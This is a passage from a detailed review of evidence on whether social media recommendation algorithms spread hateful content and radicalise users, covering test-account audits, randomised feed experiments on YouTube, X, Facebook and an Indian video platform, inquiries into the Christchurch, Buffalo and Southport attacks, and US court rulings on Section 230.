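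These percentages probably overstate the antisemitic share of the feed. The researchers seem to have left ordinary videos out of the count, because they recorded no videos from the fitness account's first session, although Instagram must have shown it something. If they watched videos as fast as the Dublin researchers did on TikTok, three sessions would cover about 310 videos. The wellness account's 19 antisemitic videos would then be 6% of its feed, which would still be a lot for someone who had only followed wellness creators.

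The accounts may also have accidentally caused the feed to recommend more conspiratorial videos. Marks writes that they did not like, share or save such videos but did record their links. A video may keep playing while its link is being recorded. On X, copying a link also counts 40 times as much as a like, though Instagram's weights are unknown.

The two accounts received some of the same antisemitic videos, which Marks takes as a sign of "a deeper failure in the algorithmic architecture". Overlapping audiences could also explain this, as with the parenting group. The main links between ordinary and antisemitic material were complaints about processed food and videos about Jeffrey Epstein, the convicted sex offender, and both subjects attract a wide range of viewers. Some videos named no target but used a juice emoji in place of "Jews" or played the Jewish folk song "Hava Nagila" in the background,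 which a classifier that reads only text would miss.

Stub reports in *Instagram pushes mainstream wellness users toward antisemitic content, watchdog says* that the group called its work exploratory and acknowledged the small sample. Meta did not respond to the newspaper before publication.

### Responsiveness and prevalence

A test account that lingers on hateful clips measures how strongly the feed reacts to apparent interest. How often real users see such clips also depends on how many of them show that interest.

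Suppose hateful clips make up 60% of the feed for users who linger on them and 0.1% for everyone else. If 1% of users linger, hateful clips make up 0.7% of all viewing, and the users who linger receive 86% of those clips. If only one user in 1,000 lingers, the overall share is 0.16%. Test accounts would give the same results in both cases, 60% if they lingered and 0.1% if they didn't.

How a feed responds to its user still matters to a platform that wants to protect the people most receptive to hatred. A filter that worked equally well for everyone would not let a feed become mostly antisemitic within an hour.

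Outside researchers need donated data to measure prevalence. These are viewing histories that users download from the platform and share with them. Pecher and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Savvas Zannettou and others that used donated TikTok histories, but it examined how people engage with recommended videos. Labelling the hateful clips in such histories would give a direct estimate of prevalence for the donors. That estimate would be hard to apply to all users, because people who watch extremist clips may be less willing to share their histories.

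### Test accounts run by AI agents

In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) propose giving test accounts more lifelike behaviour. They wrote 14 personas from American census data and a survey of political types. The language model GPT-4o played each persona on 80 accounts, reading every post and choosing whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on. The 1,120 accounts used X for 24 days after the November 2024 election, dividing their time between the algorithmic For You feed and the chronological Following feed.

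The researchers measured amplification against the Following feed. Amplification of 39% for toxic posts, for example, raised their share from 3.9% to about 5.4%.

| Content | Share of Following feed | Amplification, all agents | Left-leaning agents | Right-leaning agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39% | +80% | −4% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32% | +37% | +26% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23% | +22% | +25% |
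| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6% | −1% | −17% |

The differences of −6%, −4% and −1% could be due to chance. The For You feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the differences reflect the whole effect of switching feeds, not just ranking. They were measured before X rebuilt its system.

The method's main advantage is that it separates the effect of a user's profile from the effect of their behaviour. When Swedish Radio's accounts posing as boys received more politics than those posing as girls, this could have been due to the profile's gender or to a difference in how the reporters scrolled. Morosini and colleagues gave accounts with the same persona different apparent ages, genders or locations, so any systematic difference had to come from X. On average, these changes had no clear effect. For individual personas, 26 of 252 comparisons were statistically significant,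 about twice as many as expected by chance, and the effects went in both directions.

The researchers checked their labels for political and polarising posts against 200 posts labelled by hand, but this did not test whether the agents behave like people. They argue that agents do not have to imitate people faithfully, as long as accounts with the same persona behave identically and realistically enough for the platform to personalise their feeds. This argument supports the comparisons between apparent ages or genders well, but it is weaker for the amplification figures, because the agents' choices shaped their feeds and the instructions pushed them to react to at least one post in five.

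Agents would be most useful for estimating prevalence, since researchers could weight the personas to match the population. But the agents would have to linger on hateful posts as often as real people do, and researchers can measure that only from records of real users.

Morosini and colleagues suggest that platforms could test algorithm changes on agents before release, and that regulators could run a standard set of agents to check compliance. Engineers could then see whether a new ranking model sends more hateful posts past an old filter before users are exposed to them. A regulator would have to keep its accounts secret, because a company that recognised them could give them a cleaner feed than other users get.

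## Randomised experiments on what feeds do to opinions

Test accounts have no opinions, so an audit that uses them cannot show whether a feed changes people's opinions. Surveys record real people's opinions, but people who see a lot of hostile content often differed from others before they saw it.

Suppose 300 of a platform's 1,000 users already dislike the other political party and rate it 20 on a scale from 0 to 100, while the other 700 rate it 50. The recommender sends hostile posts mainly to the 300 because they respond to them. A researcher who compares heavy viewers of these posts with light viewers will find a gap of 30 points, even if the posts have changed nobody's opinion. Adjusting for age, education or party removes only the differences the researcher has measured.

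Random assignment avoids this because chance decides who gets which feed. If a coin toss gives half of the users a feed with more hostile posts, each half will include about 150 of the 300, and both halves will start with an average rating of about 41. If a month later the average is 39 in the half with the hostile feed and 41 in the other, the hostile feed has probably lowered ratings by about two points. Chance also produces small gaps between groups, so researchers looking for effects of one or two points need large groups.

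Many persuasion experiments assign people a video to watch, which measures its effect on everyone, including those who would never have chosen it. Randomising the recommendations instead lets people choose what to watch while keeping the groups comparable.

### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) took this approach in four experiments with 8,883 Americans, reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a website that resembled YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage.

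In the first three experiments, participants answered questions about the issue, then returned a week later to watch up to five videos and answer the questions again. After each video, they chose the next from four recommendations. A "balanced" system offered two videos from each side of the debate, while a "slanted" one offered three from the same side as the video they had just watched and one from the other. People with liberal or conservative views on the issue began with a video from their own side, and moderates with one from a randomly chosen side. Participants had to watch at least 30 seconds of each video and spent an average of 23 minutes on the site.

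Compared with balanced recommendations, the slanted system led liberals to choose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often and conservatives to choose them 12 points less often.

The researchers combined the answers on policy into a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). They could reliably detect shifts as small as 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the experiment. Most comparisons between the two systems showed no significant difference. The exceptions came from the third experiment, which was about the minimum wage and had the largest sample. The slanted system made conservatives' views more conservative by 0.03, and those of moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. A shift of 0.05 is equivalent to a fifth of participants moving one step to the right on every five-point question. The second experiment covered the same issue with people recruited through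 a different survey company and did not show these effects. None of the three experiments showed clear effects on trust in the media or hostility between parties.

The slanted system was a weaker treatment than it may sound. Its recommendations followed the last video watched, so one choice from the other side reversed the slant. For someone choosing at random, 75% of first choices would match the side of the opening video, followed by 62.5%, 56% and 53% of the next three. The average is 62%, compared with 50% under the balanced system, which amounts to about half a video in four choices. The 12-point change among conservatives is also about half a video, and the 6-point change among liberals is about a quarter of a video. It would be surprising if so small a difference had greatly changed anyone's politics.

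Liu and colleagues defend the short exposure by pointing out that people in comparable experiments published in the same journal over the previous decade saw the persuasive material for a median of 101 seconds, and that some of those experiments had strong effects. However, a typical persuasion experiment compares people who see a message with people who don't, while everyone in this study watched political videos and only the mix differed.

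The fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole more directly. Its 1,032 participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either became steadily more extreme or stayed at the same level. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect on their views. Moderates who watched a conservative sequence ended up somewhat more conservative than those who watched a liberal one, so the survey could detect persuasion.

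The choice of topics limits how far the results apply to extremism. The researchers considered subjects from the debate about radicalisation, such as white nationalism and vaccine scepticism, but decided that experiments on them would raise serious ethical problems. They picked gun control because conspiracy theories about school shootings are a well-known example of a rabbit hole, and the minimum wage because opinion on it is less divided by party. Many Americans had heard arguments about both issues for years. A video about an unfamiliar conspiracy theory might have more effect, because viewers would not already have a settled opinion.

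Since 2019, studies of the real YouTube have measured the recommender together with its filter. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by making recommendations more one-sided than those YouTube was offering, so YouTube having already fixed the problem cannot explain the small effects. But their recommendations did not respond to viewing history, and they could not test effects over months or in a small group of unusually susceptible people.

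### Turning X's algorithm on and off

A much longer field experiment on X, which used people's own accounts, found a conservative shift. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*) paid active American users to keep to either the algorithmic For You feed or the chronological Following feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. They worked without X's cooperation, and 4,965 people completed the study.

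About three-quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, and the rest the chronological one. The researchers assigned feeds at random within both groups, so they could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, and of turning it off among the other 3,759.

| Outcome | Level among those who stayed on the chronological feed | Change when the algorithm was turned on | Change when it was turned off |
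|---|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues Republicans consider important | 37.8% | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Followed a political activist's account | 12.0% | +2.3 | −0.7 |

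The first four changes after turning the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the changes after turning it off are. An index of all the questions about policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction when the algorithm was turned on. If opinions follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

The researchers used a browser extension to compare the two feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Liberal posts outnumbered them in both, at 33.0% and 32.0%. The feeds differed more in their sources. News organisations supplied 11.3% of posts in the algorithmic feed and 26.7% in the chronological one, while political activists supplied 27.3% and 21.5%.

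Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain why turning the algorithm off changed so little. The algorithm shows users posts by activists they don't yet follow, and some users start following those activists. If these users later choose the chronological feed, they still see the activists' posts, because it shows everything from followed accounts. The researchers checked this by looking at what users' chronological feeds would have contained at the end of the study. The feeds of people newly exposed to the algorithm would have had 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

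The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the shift in opinion. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed, so a difference of 3.7 points amounts to about ten people. They also never turned the algorithm on and then off again for the same participants, and inferred that its effects last by looking at a different group, who had been using it all along. People who had chosen the chronological feed may react differently to the same posts. The difference between the two groups remained when the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they acknowledge that personality could explain some of it.

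If the mechanism is right, the 2020 Facebook experiment is weak evidence of how the algorithm had affected its participants before the study. The experiment replaced the algorithm with a chronological feed and found no change in attitudes, but participants had already used the algorithm, and years of recommendations could have shaped whom they followed.

Turning X's algorithm on or off did not affect which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side. Turning it on moved the combined measure by only 0.004 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that party loyalty is too stable to change in a few weeks, while opinions about a current investigation or war are easier to move. Those opinions also seem to have shifted mainly among Republicans and independents, and little among Democrats. The algorithm therefore seems to have strengthened existing leanings more than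 it converted opponents, though the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

The algorithm X used in 2023 predates the single large model it uses now, and it promoted conservative posts in particular. An algorithm that amplified both sides might move opinions in both directions, or its effects might cancel out on average.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching between feeds changes many things at once, from the number of news reports to the age of the posts. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only the position of political posts that were hostile to the other party or to democracy. *Science* published the study in 2025.

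A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile. These made up about a tenth of what participants saw before the intervention.

The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer in the summer of 2024. They installed a browser extension that could rearrange the For You feed as it loaded. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. Over the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and, for others, added hostile posts from their own side of politics. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

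| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, surveyed after the experiment (0 to 100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, surveyed in the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, surveyed in the feed (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare the change of about two points with roughly three years of growing hostility between American parties. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but it doesn't mean a week of reranking reversed three years of that growth. The estimates are also imprecise. The true increase in warmth from seeing fewer hostile posts could plausibly be between 0.15 and 4.06 points.

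Removing nine-tenths of the hostile posts had about as large an effect as adding a quarter more. If every post had the same influence, the removal should have had about four times the effect. Perhaps the inserted posts were more noticeable, or the first few hostile posts someone sees each day matter more than the rest, but the estimates are too uncertain to tell.

The changes in anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey, the day after the experiment. Nobody measured how long the change in warmth lasted. The researchers accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened. In a comment for the Science Media Centre, a researcher who had worked on an earlier study of echo chambers warned against generalising from people with such political feeds in the most heated phase of an election.

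About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so few are likely to have adjusted their answers to please the researchers. Reranking also had no measurable effect on how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that hiding toxic text reduced time on Facebook, but their extension removed posts altogether and targeted insults of every kind. The posts that Piccardi's team moved were no more engaging than other political posts, which may be why making them harder to find didn't measurably reduce use of X.

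### Five alternative rankings over six months

A team led by Jonathan Stray, who also co-wrote the 2021 study of how companies adjust recommenders, tested whether such effects last and extend to other platforms. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, report results for 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer between September 2024 and February 2025. A browser extension left the feeds of 2,729 people alone and gave everyone else one of five new rankings:

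- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments that scored highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** also moved insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage down.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value.
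- **Add News** inserted reports from 95 credible news organisations, matched to the user's interests.

Across all five rankings, an index of hostility between parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Stray and colleagues consider this similar to the 2.1 points that Piccardi's team found earlier on X. But Piccardi's team measured only warmth towards the other party, whereas part of the 1.5 points came from people feeling less warmly towards their own. The improvement in feelings about opponents was therefore smaller than the comparison suggests.

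Only the second and fifth rankings had individually significant effects, of 0.042 and 0.044 standard deviations, although the estimates for the other three were in the same direction. Moving constructive posts up had a significant effect only when combined with moving outrage down, but the difference between doing both and only moving constructive posts up could be due to chance.

Three of the ten main outcomes that the researchers had named in advance changed significantly: hostility, time spent on the platforms and participants' reports of their experiences there. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. Although hostility fell, participants reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the rankings that inserted news or challenged stereotypes.

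Survey responses fell from 16,823 in the first round to 3,739 in the last, just before the presidential inauguration in January 2025. People with new rankings did not drop out more than those with ordinary feeds, so dropout does not bias the comparison between them, but those who remained may be more patient or more interested in the study than most users. The extension also could not alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. If the rankings work, applying them on phones too would probably have a larger effect.

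### Random posts for two million users in India

All of these experiments recruited volunteers in the United States. For *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), the economist Aarushi Kalra instead persuaded a large Indian platform to change the feeds of a random sample of its users. Kalra calls the platform "TipTop" to conceal its identity. It resembles TikTok and has about 200 million monthly users. Participants had agreed to such tests by accepting the terms of service, but did not know they were taking part in one.

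From February to December 2023, TipTop replaced personalised recommendations with random ones for about two million people, while another six million kept the usual algorithm. Kalra analysed 231,814 active users of the Hindi version. Google software rated the text of posts for toxicity, and Kalra focused on posts attacking India's Muslim minority, the target of most toxic political posts on the platform.

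TipTop's model describes each user's tastes with a list of numbers, as Phoenix does on X. For the treated users, TipTop replaced this list with random numbers close to the average user's. Their new feed was therefore roughly what an average user would see, including the average amount of hateful content, rather than a random selection from everything on the platform.

| Users, by how toxic their feeds were beforehand | Toxic posts viewed in a month with personalised feeds | With random feeds |
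|---|---|---|
| Least toxic fifth | 10 | 13 |
| All users | 19 | 14 |
| Most toxic fifth | 38 | About 19 |

Personalisation had concentrated hateful posts on the people most receptive to them and shown fewer to everyone else. Removing it halved exposure among the most receptive people but raised exposure by about a third among those who had seen the least.

Exposure to toxic posts fell by 27% on average, partly because people used the platform less. Time on TipTop fell by 35% and the number of posts viewed by 14%. If the mix of posts had not changed, people would have seen 14% fewer toxic posts, so lower use accounts for about half of the fall. *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour* (2026), the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of a more recent talk by Kalra, attributes the fall mainly to lower use by people with a strong interest in toxic posts.

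Users also shared 20% fewer toxic posts, a smaller reduction than the fall in viewing. They had become more likely to share each toxic post they did see. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* explains this with a model in which what people share depends partly on their feed and partly on their own taste:

Toxic share of what a user shares = (toxic share of feed)^θ × (toxic share the user prefers)^(1−θ)

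The estimate of θ is 0.16, on a scale where 0 means the feed has no influence on what people pass on and 1 means they simply pass on what they see. For someone who prefers 8% toxic posts, halving the toxic share of their feed to 4% would lower the toxic share of what they pass on only to about 7.2%.

This model treats tastes as fixed, so it cannot show whether years of hateful recommendations had created them. Kalra's survey comes closer to testing this. It asked more than 8,000 users about their political attitudes, mostly after the experiment had ended, and found no difference between those with random and personalised feeds. It was precise enough to rule out differences of 5 percentage points or more. The shifts on X were between 4.7 and 7.4 points, so an effect near the bottom of that range could have gone undetected in India. As on X, users had also spent months or years with the algorithm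 before losing it, and any earlier influence on their opinions may have persisted.

### Why the results differ

The five studies changed different things, for periods from a few minutes to most of a year:

| Setting | What changed | Duration | People | Effect on opinions or hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of YouTube | Slant or extremity of videos on one issue | 23 minutes on average in the main experiments | 8,883 Americans | Mostly none detected; at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
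| X, 2023 | Algorithmic or chronological feed | 7 weeks | 4,965 active American users | Policy views 0.12 standard deviations more conservative when turned on; no change when turned off; none in hostility |
| X, 2024 | Position of hostile political posts | 7 days | 1,256 American partisans with political feeds | About 2 points in 100 in feelings towards the other party |
| Facebook, Reddit and X | Five rankings that favoured constructive posts or news | Up to 6 months | 9,386 American computer users | Gap in warmth between the parties 1.5 points smaller |
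| "TipTop" | Random instead of personalised posts | Almost 11 months | 231,814 Hindi-speaking users, over 8,000 surveyed | None detected; effects below 5 points possible |

Seven days of reranking changed feelings towards the other party and seven weeks of X's algorithm did not, so duration does not explain the difference. The type of content may matter more. The researcher quoted by the Science Media Centre suggested that changing how much people see from each political side often does little, while changing how much animosity they see has a measurable effect. That fits the results on hostility but not the shift in policy views on X, where the algorithm showed people more from activists and less from news organisations, and their opinions moved without any increase in dislike of the other party.

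The studies also differ in how small an effect they could detect. The average effect of the five rankings was less than a quarter of the effect that X's algorithm had on policy views, and an experiment with a thousand people would almost certainly have missed it. When a smaller study reports no effect, the range of effects it rules out is more informative than the null result itself.

Each of the four experiments on real platforms changed the feeds of only a small share of users. Those users' friends still had ordinary feeds, and creators had no reason to change what they posted. If a platform demoted outrage for everyone, creators might produce less of it, and the effect could be larger than in any of these studies. Creators might also learn to express the same hostility in words the classifier doesn't recognise.

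### No measure of recruitment into extremism

These experiments measured hostility between parties and opinions on policy and current events. None measured recruitment into extremism. Becoming more worried about immigration or rating the other party two points lower is not radicalisation, and some participants could have been radicalised even in a study that found no such changes.

Stray and colleagues came closest to measuring radicalisation. They asked about support for partisan violence and found no significant effect. But their rankings were meant to make feeds more constructive, so the result is evidence that better feeds did not measurably reduce support for violence over a few months. It does not show whether extremist recommendations increase that support. A sample of 9,386 people is also far too small to detect a change that affects one user in 10,000.

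A direct test that recommended extremist videos to randomly chosen people would be hard to justify. A platform could instead withhold such recommendations from a random half of its users, but it would also have to follow people who left. In India, the users with the most hateful feeds reduced their use of the platform the most when personalisation stopped. In Kalra's survey, they reported spending more time on other platforms, where the experiment could not record what they saw.

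## Attacks and riots before inquiries, courts and regulators

Even the largest experiments on feeds could not detect an effect that leads one user in a million to violence. Inquiries and lawsuits start with people who have already killed or rioted and trace what they saw online. This can uncover details that any survey would miss, but nobody can observe what the same person would have done with a different feed.

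### Christchurch and the attacker's use of YouTube

On 15 March 2019 Brenton Tarrant, an Australian white supremacist, murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. The Royal Commission of Inquiry's *Ko tō tātou kāinga tēnei* (2020) is the main official account of how he came to do it. Tarrant claimed that he seldom commented on extreme right-wing sites and that YouTube was "a far more significant source of information and inspiration", as quoted by Lawfare. The Commission had "no doubt" that he visited right-wing forums and subscribed to right-wing YouTube channels, Vice reported. It also found that far-right communities and material online had affected his thinking, according to Newshub's *Christchurch terror attack gunman donated to far-right YouTuber Stefan Molyneux* (2020).

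These findings cover what Tarrant watched and read but don't show how he came across it. He could have found the channels through recommendations, searches, links on forums or guest appearances on other shows. Researchers and reporters still responded by criticising YouTube's algorithm, and WIRED described social platforms as "instrumental in radicalizing" him, a stronger claim about cause.

Tarrant was a committed supporter by the time he donated to Molyneux, the neo-Nazi site Daily Stormer and the Austrian activist Martin Sellner. Like the subscriptions in Chen and colleagues' study, the donations do not show whether a recommendation came first. YouTube announced its filter for borderline videos only seven weeks before the attack, so he must have watched most of the videos that shaped his views without the filter in place.

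### Buffalo and the Attorney General's findings

On 14 May 2022, Payton Gendron, a white 18-year-old, killed ten Black people and wounded three others at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. He believed in the "Great Replacement", the conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations with immigrants and people of colour.

Letitia James, New York's Attorney General, published an investigation that October. Her office concluded that anonymous and barely moderated sites, above all 4chan, where he had seen footage of the Christchurch attack, had radicalised Gendron. He kept a diary of his plans on the chat service Discord and livestreamed the shooting on Twitch. James called for delays on livestreams, penalties for spreading videos that killers make of their crimes, and a change to federal law so that platforms would keep their immunity only if they took reasonable steps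 against such material.

4chan is a poor example of a harmful recommender because it does not use an algorithm to choose content for each user. Even a perfect filter on YouTube would not have kept Gendron from reading it. Survivors and victims' relatives also sued the mainstream platforms, alleging that Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and others had fed him racist material and made him addicted. Gendron could have used 4chan and also received extreme recommendations elsewhere. *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting* (Peltz, 2026) reports that at a hearing in 2023 he blamed hatred and his belief in things he had read on the internet. His statement supports an online influence but does not establish how the material reached him.

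### What extremists' own accounts can establish

Caleb Cain, an American who had left the far right, gave The New York Times his YouTube history in 2019. It listed more than 12,000 videos, so the newspaper could check his memory of moving from self-help to far-right channels. Left-wing YouTubers who argued against those channels later helped change his mind. The history confirmed what he had watched and in what order, but did not include the recommendations he had ignored.

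A larger collection of accounts comes from people who were still active. Byline Times' *How YouTube's Algorithm Pushed People Into Neo-Nazism* describes a study by Tony Karas, a criminologist at City St George's, University of London. Karas reviewed about 1,000 hours of material in which 40 activists from Patriotic Alternative, a British fascist group, explained how they had joined the far right. Thirty-three of the 40 named social media as important, and about three-quarters of the 40 named YouTube.

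The activists most often cited Carl Benjamin's YouTube channel as a gateway. His debate with Richard Spencer linked mainstream and white supremacist audiences in Lewis's network. One activist recalled moving from Benjamin and the American conservative Ben Shapiro to the group's own leaders, and then to a 12-hour neo-Nazi film. Another, James Owens, said YouTube had played him a six-hour pro-Hitler film while he was doing his washing.

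Karas considers the algorithm's role in these journeys "undeniable". Owens describes a long extremist film starting without his choosing it, something browsing studies rarely capture. If he remembers correctly, he watched it because YouTube offered it. He cannot know whether he would have become a neo-Nazi anyway.

The 40 accounts also lack a comparison group. If three-quarters of British men of the same age would name YouTube as an important influence on their politics, the activists' answers would be no different from those of their peers. To estimate the effect of the recommendations, Karas would also need to know how many people watched the same videos and never joined.

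Some details of the activists' accounts are also open to doubt. The activists told their stories on podcasts and in interviews, often to sympathetic audiences, and "red pill" stories of sudden political awakening are a familiar genre on the far right. People who tell such stories may leave out the influence of friends or family, or an earlier dislike of immigrants, and those who have left the movement may find it easier to blame an algorithm than their own choices. Testimony is most useful when researchers can check it against a viewing record and when it describes a route they can look for in larger samples.

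YouTube told Byline Times that it had terminated the main channels in question years ago. That would limit how many people could follow the same route today, but it isn't evidence against the activists' accounts of earlier years.

Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, attributes a bigger role to recommendations in an August 2026 publication on online radicalisation. According to Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Radikalisierung* (2026), the BfV writes that social isolation and personal difficulties, sometimes combined with mental health problems, typically come first, and that opaque algorithms favouring controversial content then play an "outstanding role". It says young people start with harmless "semi-political" posts and gradually enter an echo chamber where the material becomes more radical. Many of them combine several anti-democratic ideologies instead of adopting one.

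The BfV's description of gradual escalation resembles Tufekci's. But the service mentions Telegram most often, where people mainly read groups and channels they have joined. It cites a Telegram group called "Brenton Fanclub", after the Christchurch attacker, where a 15-year-old and a 19-year-old separately threatened attacks on a school, a mosque and a synagogue. Intelligence officers also mostly investigate people who have already become extremists, so they see few people who received the same recommendations and lost interest.

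### X's code and the 2024 riots in Britain

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old murdered three girls in Southport, England. Posts on X falsely identified him as a Muslim asylum seeker who had arrived by boat. Over the following days, rioters attacked a mosque and tried to set fire to buildings housing asylum seekers. Amnesty International's *UK* (2025) concluded that X's algorithmic design had played "a central role" in spreading the false claims that fuelled the violence.

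Amnesty bases part of its case on the code that Twitter published in March 2023. In that version, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like, and a reply that the post's author would answer counted 150 times as much. The code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by about four in their followers' feeds and by two in other people's. Amnesty found nothing in the ranking step that assessed whether a post was hateful, although separate filters for rule-breaking posts ran afterwards. By August 2026, X had reduced the weight of a reply to ten times that of a like.

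The penalty for reports applies to predicted reports, as Amnesty itself noted in its list of weights, so it can take effect before anyone has reported a post. Amnesty also wrote, wrongly, that the penalty depends on enough users reporting the post first.

Amnesty also cites activity on the platform. Posts speculating that the killer was a Muslim, a refugee or a foreigner received an estimated 27 million impressions within 24 hours. The false name "Ali al-Shakati" appeared among X's trending topics. Amnesty examined 292 posts and reposts by the far-right activist Tommy Robinson from 3 to 8 August and found that about 44 (15%) had passed a million views, although he had about 900,000 followers.

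These numbers show that the posts reached far beyond Robinson's followers, but not that the algorithm was responsible. Reposts, searches and links on other sites also bring in new readers, and one person can view a post several times. Amnesty acknowledges that resharing and the surge of interest during a crisis may have contributed. It had no measure of how many people would have seen the posts in a chronological feed, so it could not calculate amplification.

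The code was also 16 months old when the riots began. It did not include the trained model, many internal thresholds or the systems that enforced X's safety rules, and Amnesty accepts that it could not reconstruct how X ranked posts that week. X did not answer Amnesty's questions. The code shows one way the recommender could have spread the rumours, and the view counts show that they spread, but nobody outside X can say how much of this the recommender caused.

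One case also points to a failure of moderation. Lucy Connolly, who had fewer than 9,000 followers, posted a call to set fire to hotels housing asylum seekers, and the post received 310,000 views. X decided that the post did not break its rules on violent threats and initially left it up. A court later sentenced Connolly to 31 months in prison for stirring up racial hatred. If X's safety systems treated the post as acceptable, even a working downstream filter would have had no basis for holding it back.

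Ofcom, the British communications regulator, concluded that social media posts appeared to have contributed to the disorder. In that finding, it did not distinguish between posts that were recommended to people and posts they came across in other ways.

### Whether a recommendation counts as publishing

American courts have mostly dealt with whether Section 230, a federal law from 1996, protects platforms from liability, a question that comes before whether the platforms helped cause an attack. The law prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material that someone else provided. Congress passed it partly to overturn a New York ruling that held the online service Prodigy liable for users' defamatory posts because it screened some content. Section 230 also protects services that remove or restrict objectionable material in good faith. Platforms may therefore filter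 hateful posts without becoming liable for those they miss, but the law does not require them to filter.

The dispute is over whether recommending a post is part of publishing it or something the platform does itself. Four cases have shaped the debate:

| Case | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gonzalez v. Google | YouTube recommended Islamic State videos before the group's 2015 attacks in Paris | In 2023 the Supreme Court sent the case back without deciding the Section 230 question |
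| Anderson v. TikTok | TikTok recommended a "Blackout Challenge" video to a child who died attempting it | In 2024 the Third Circuit denied immunity and sent the case back to the trial court |
| M.P. v. Meta | Facebook directed white supremacist propaganda to the man who killed nine Black churchgoers in Charleston | In 2025 the Fourth Circuit upheld immunity, and the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal |
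| Patterson v. Meta | Platforms addicted and radicalised the Buffalo gunman | In November 2026 New York's highest court dismissed the claims |

The Supreme Court did not interpret Section 230 in Gonzalez because its ruling in a companion case, Twitter v. Taamneh, left so little of the Gonzalez family's claim. In Taamneh, the court held that platforms had not knowingly assisted a terrorist attack merely by hosting Islamic State content and recommending it with the same algorithms they used for everything else.

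The Fourth Circuit reasoned in M.P. that arranging other people's posts is what publishers have always done, like an editor choosing the front page. The Appellate Division, Fourth Department, adopted this reasoning in *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) when it dismissed the Buffalo suits. The majority argued that a service with so much content has to rank it somehow, and that if ranking made a platform responsible for a post, it would be liable for every defamatory post it recommended. In its view, nobody could plausibly allege that addiction to cat videos would have led Gendron to murder Black people, so it rejected the families' claim that the case was about addiction and not content.

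The Third Circuit took the opposite view in Anderson. The Supreme Court had written in Moody v. NetChoice (2024) that choosing and organising other people's posts is a form of expression. The Third Circuit inferred that TikTok's recommendations were TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 does not cover. Techdirt's *The Third Circuit's Section 230 Decision In Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) called this "pure poppycock". The Appellate Division added that Anderson's reasoning would not have helped the Buffalo families, because the First Amendment would protect the platforms' own speech.

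Two of the Appellate Division's judges dissented, arguing that infinite scrolling, autoplay and notifications at night are product features that a manufacturer can make safer without reviewing anyone's posts. They also thought that sending different content to each user goes beyond an editor's work. Robert Katzmann, a federal appeals judge, had made a similar distinction in an earlier dissent about Facebook's suggestions of friends and groups. He wrote that Facebook was "proactively creating networks of people". His argument fits the group recommendations in Monica Lee's presentation better than a ranked feed, because no user had written the suggestion to join.

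The Knight Institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) proposes a compromise. Platforms would keep their immunity for recommending posts unless they contributed materially to what made the content illegal, and amplification alone would not count. They could still be liable for design decisions that are separable from publishing.

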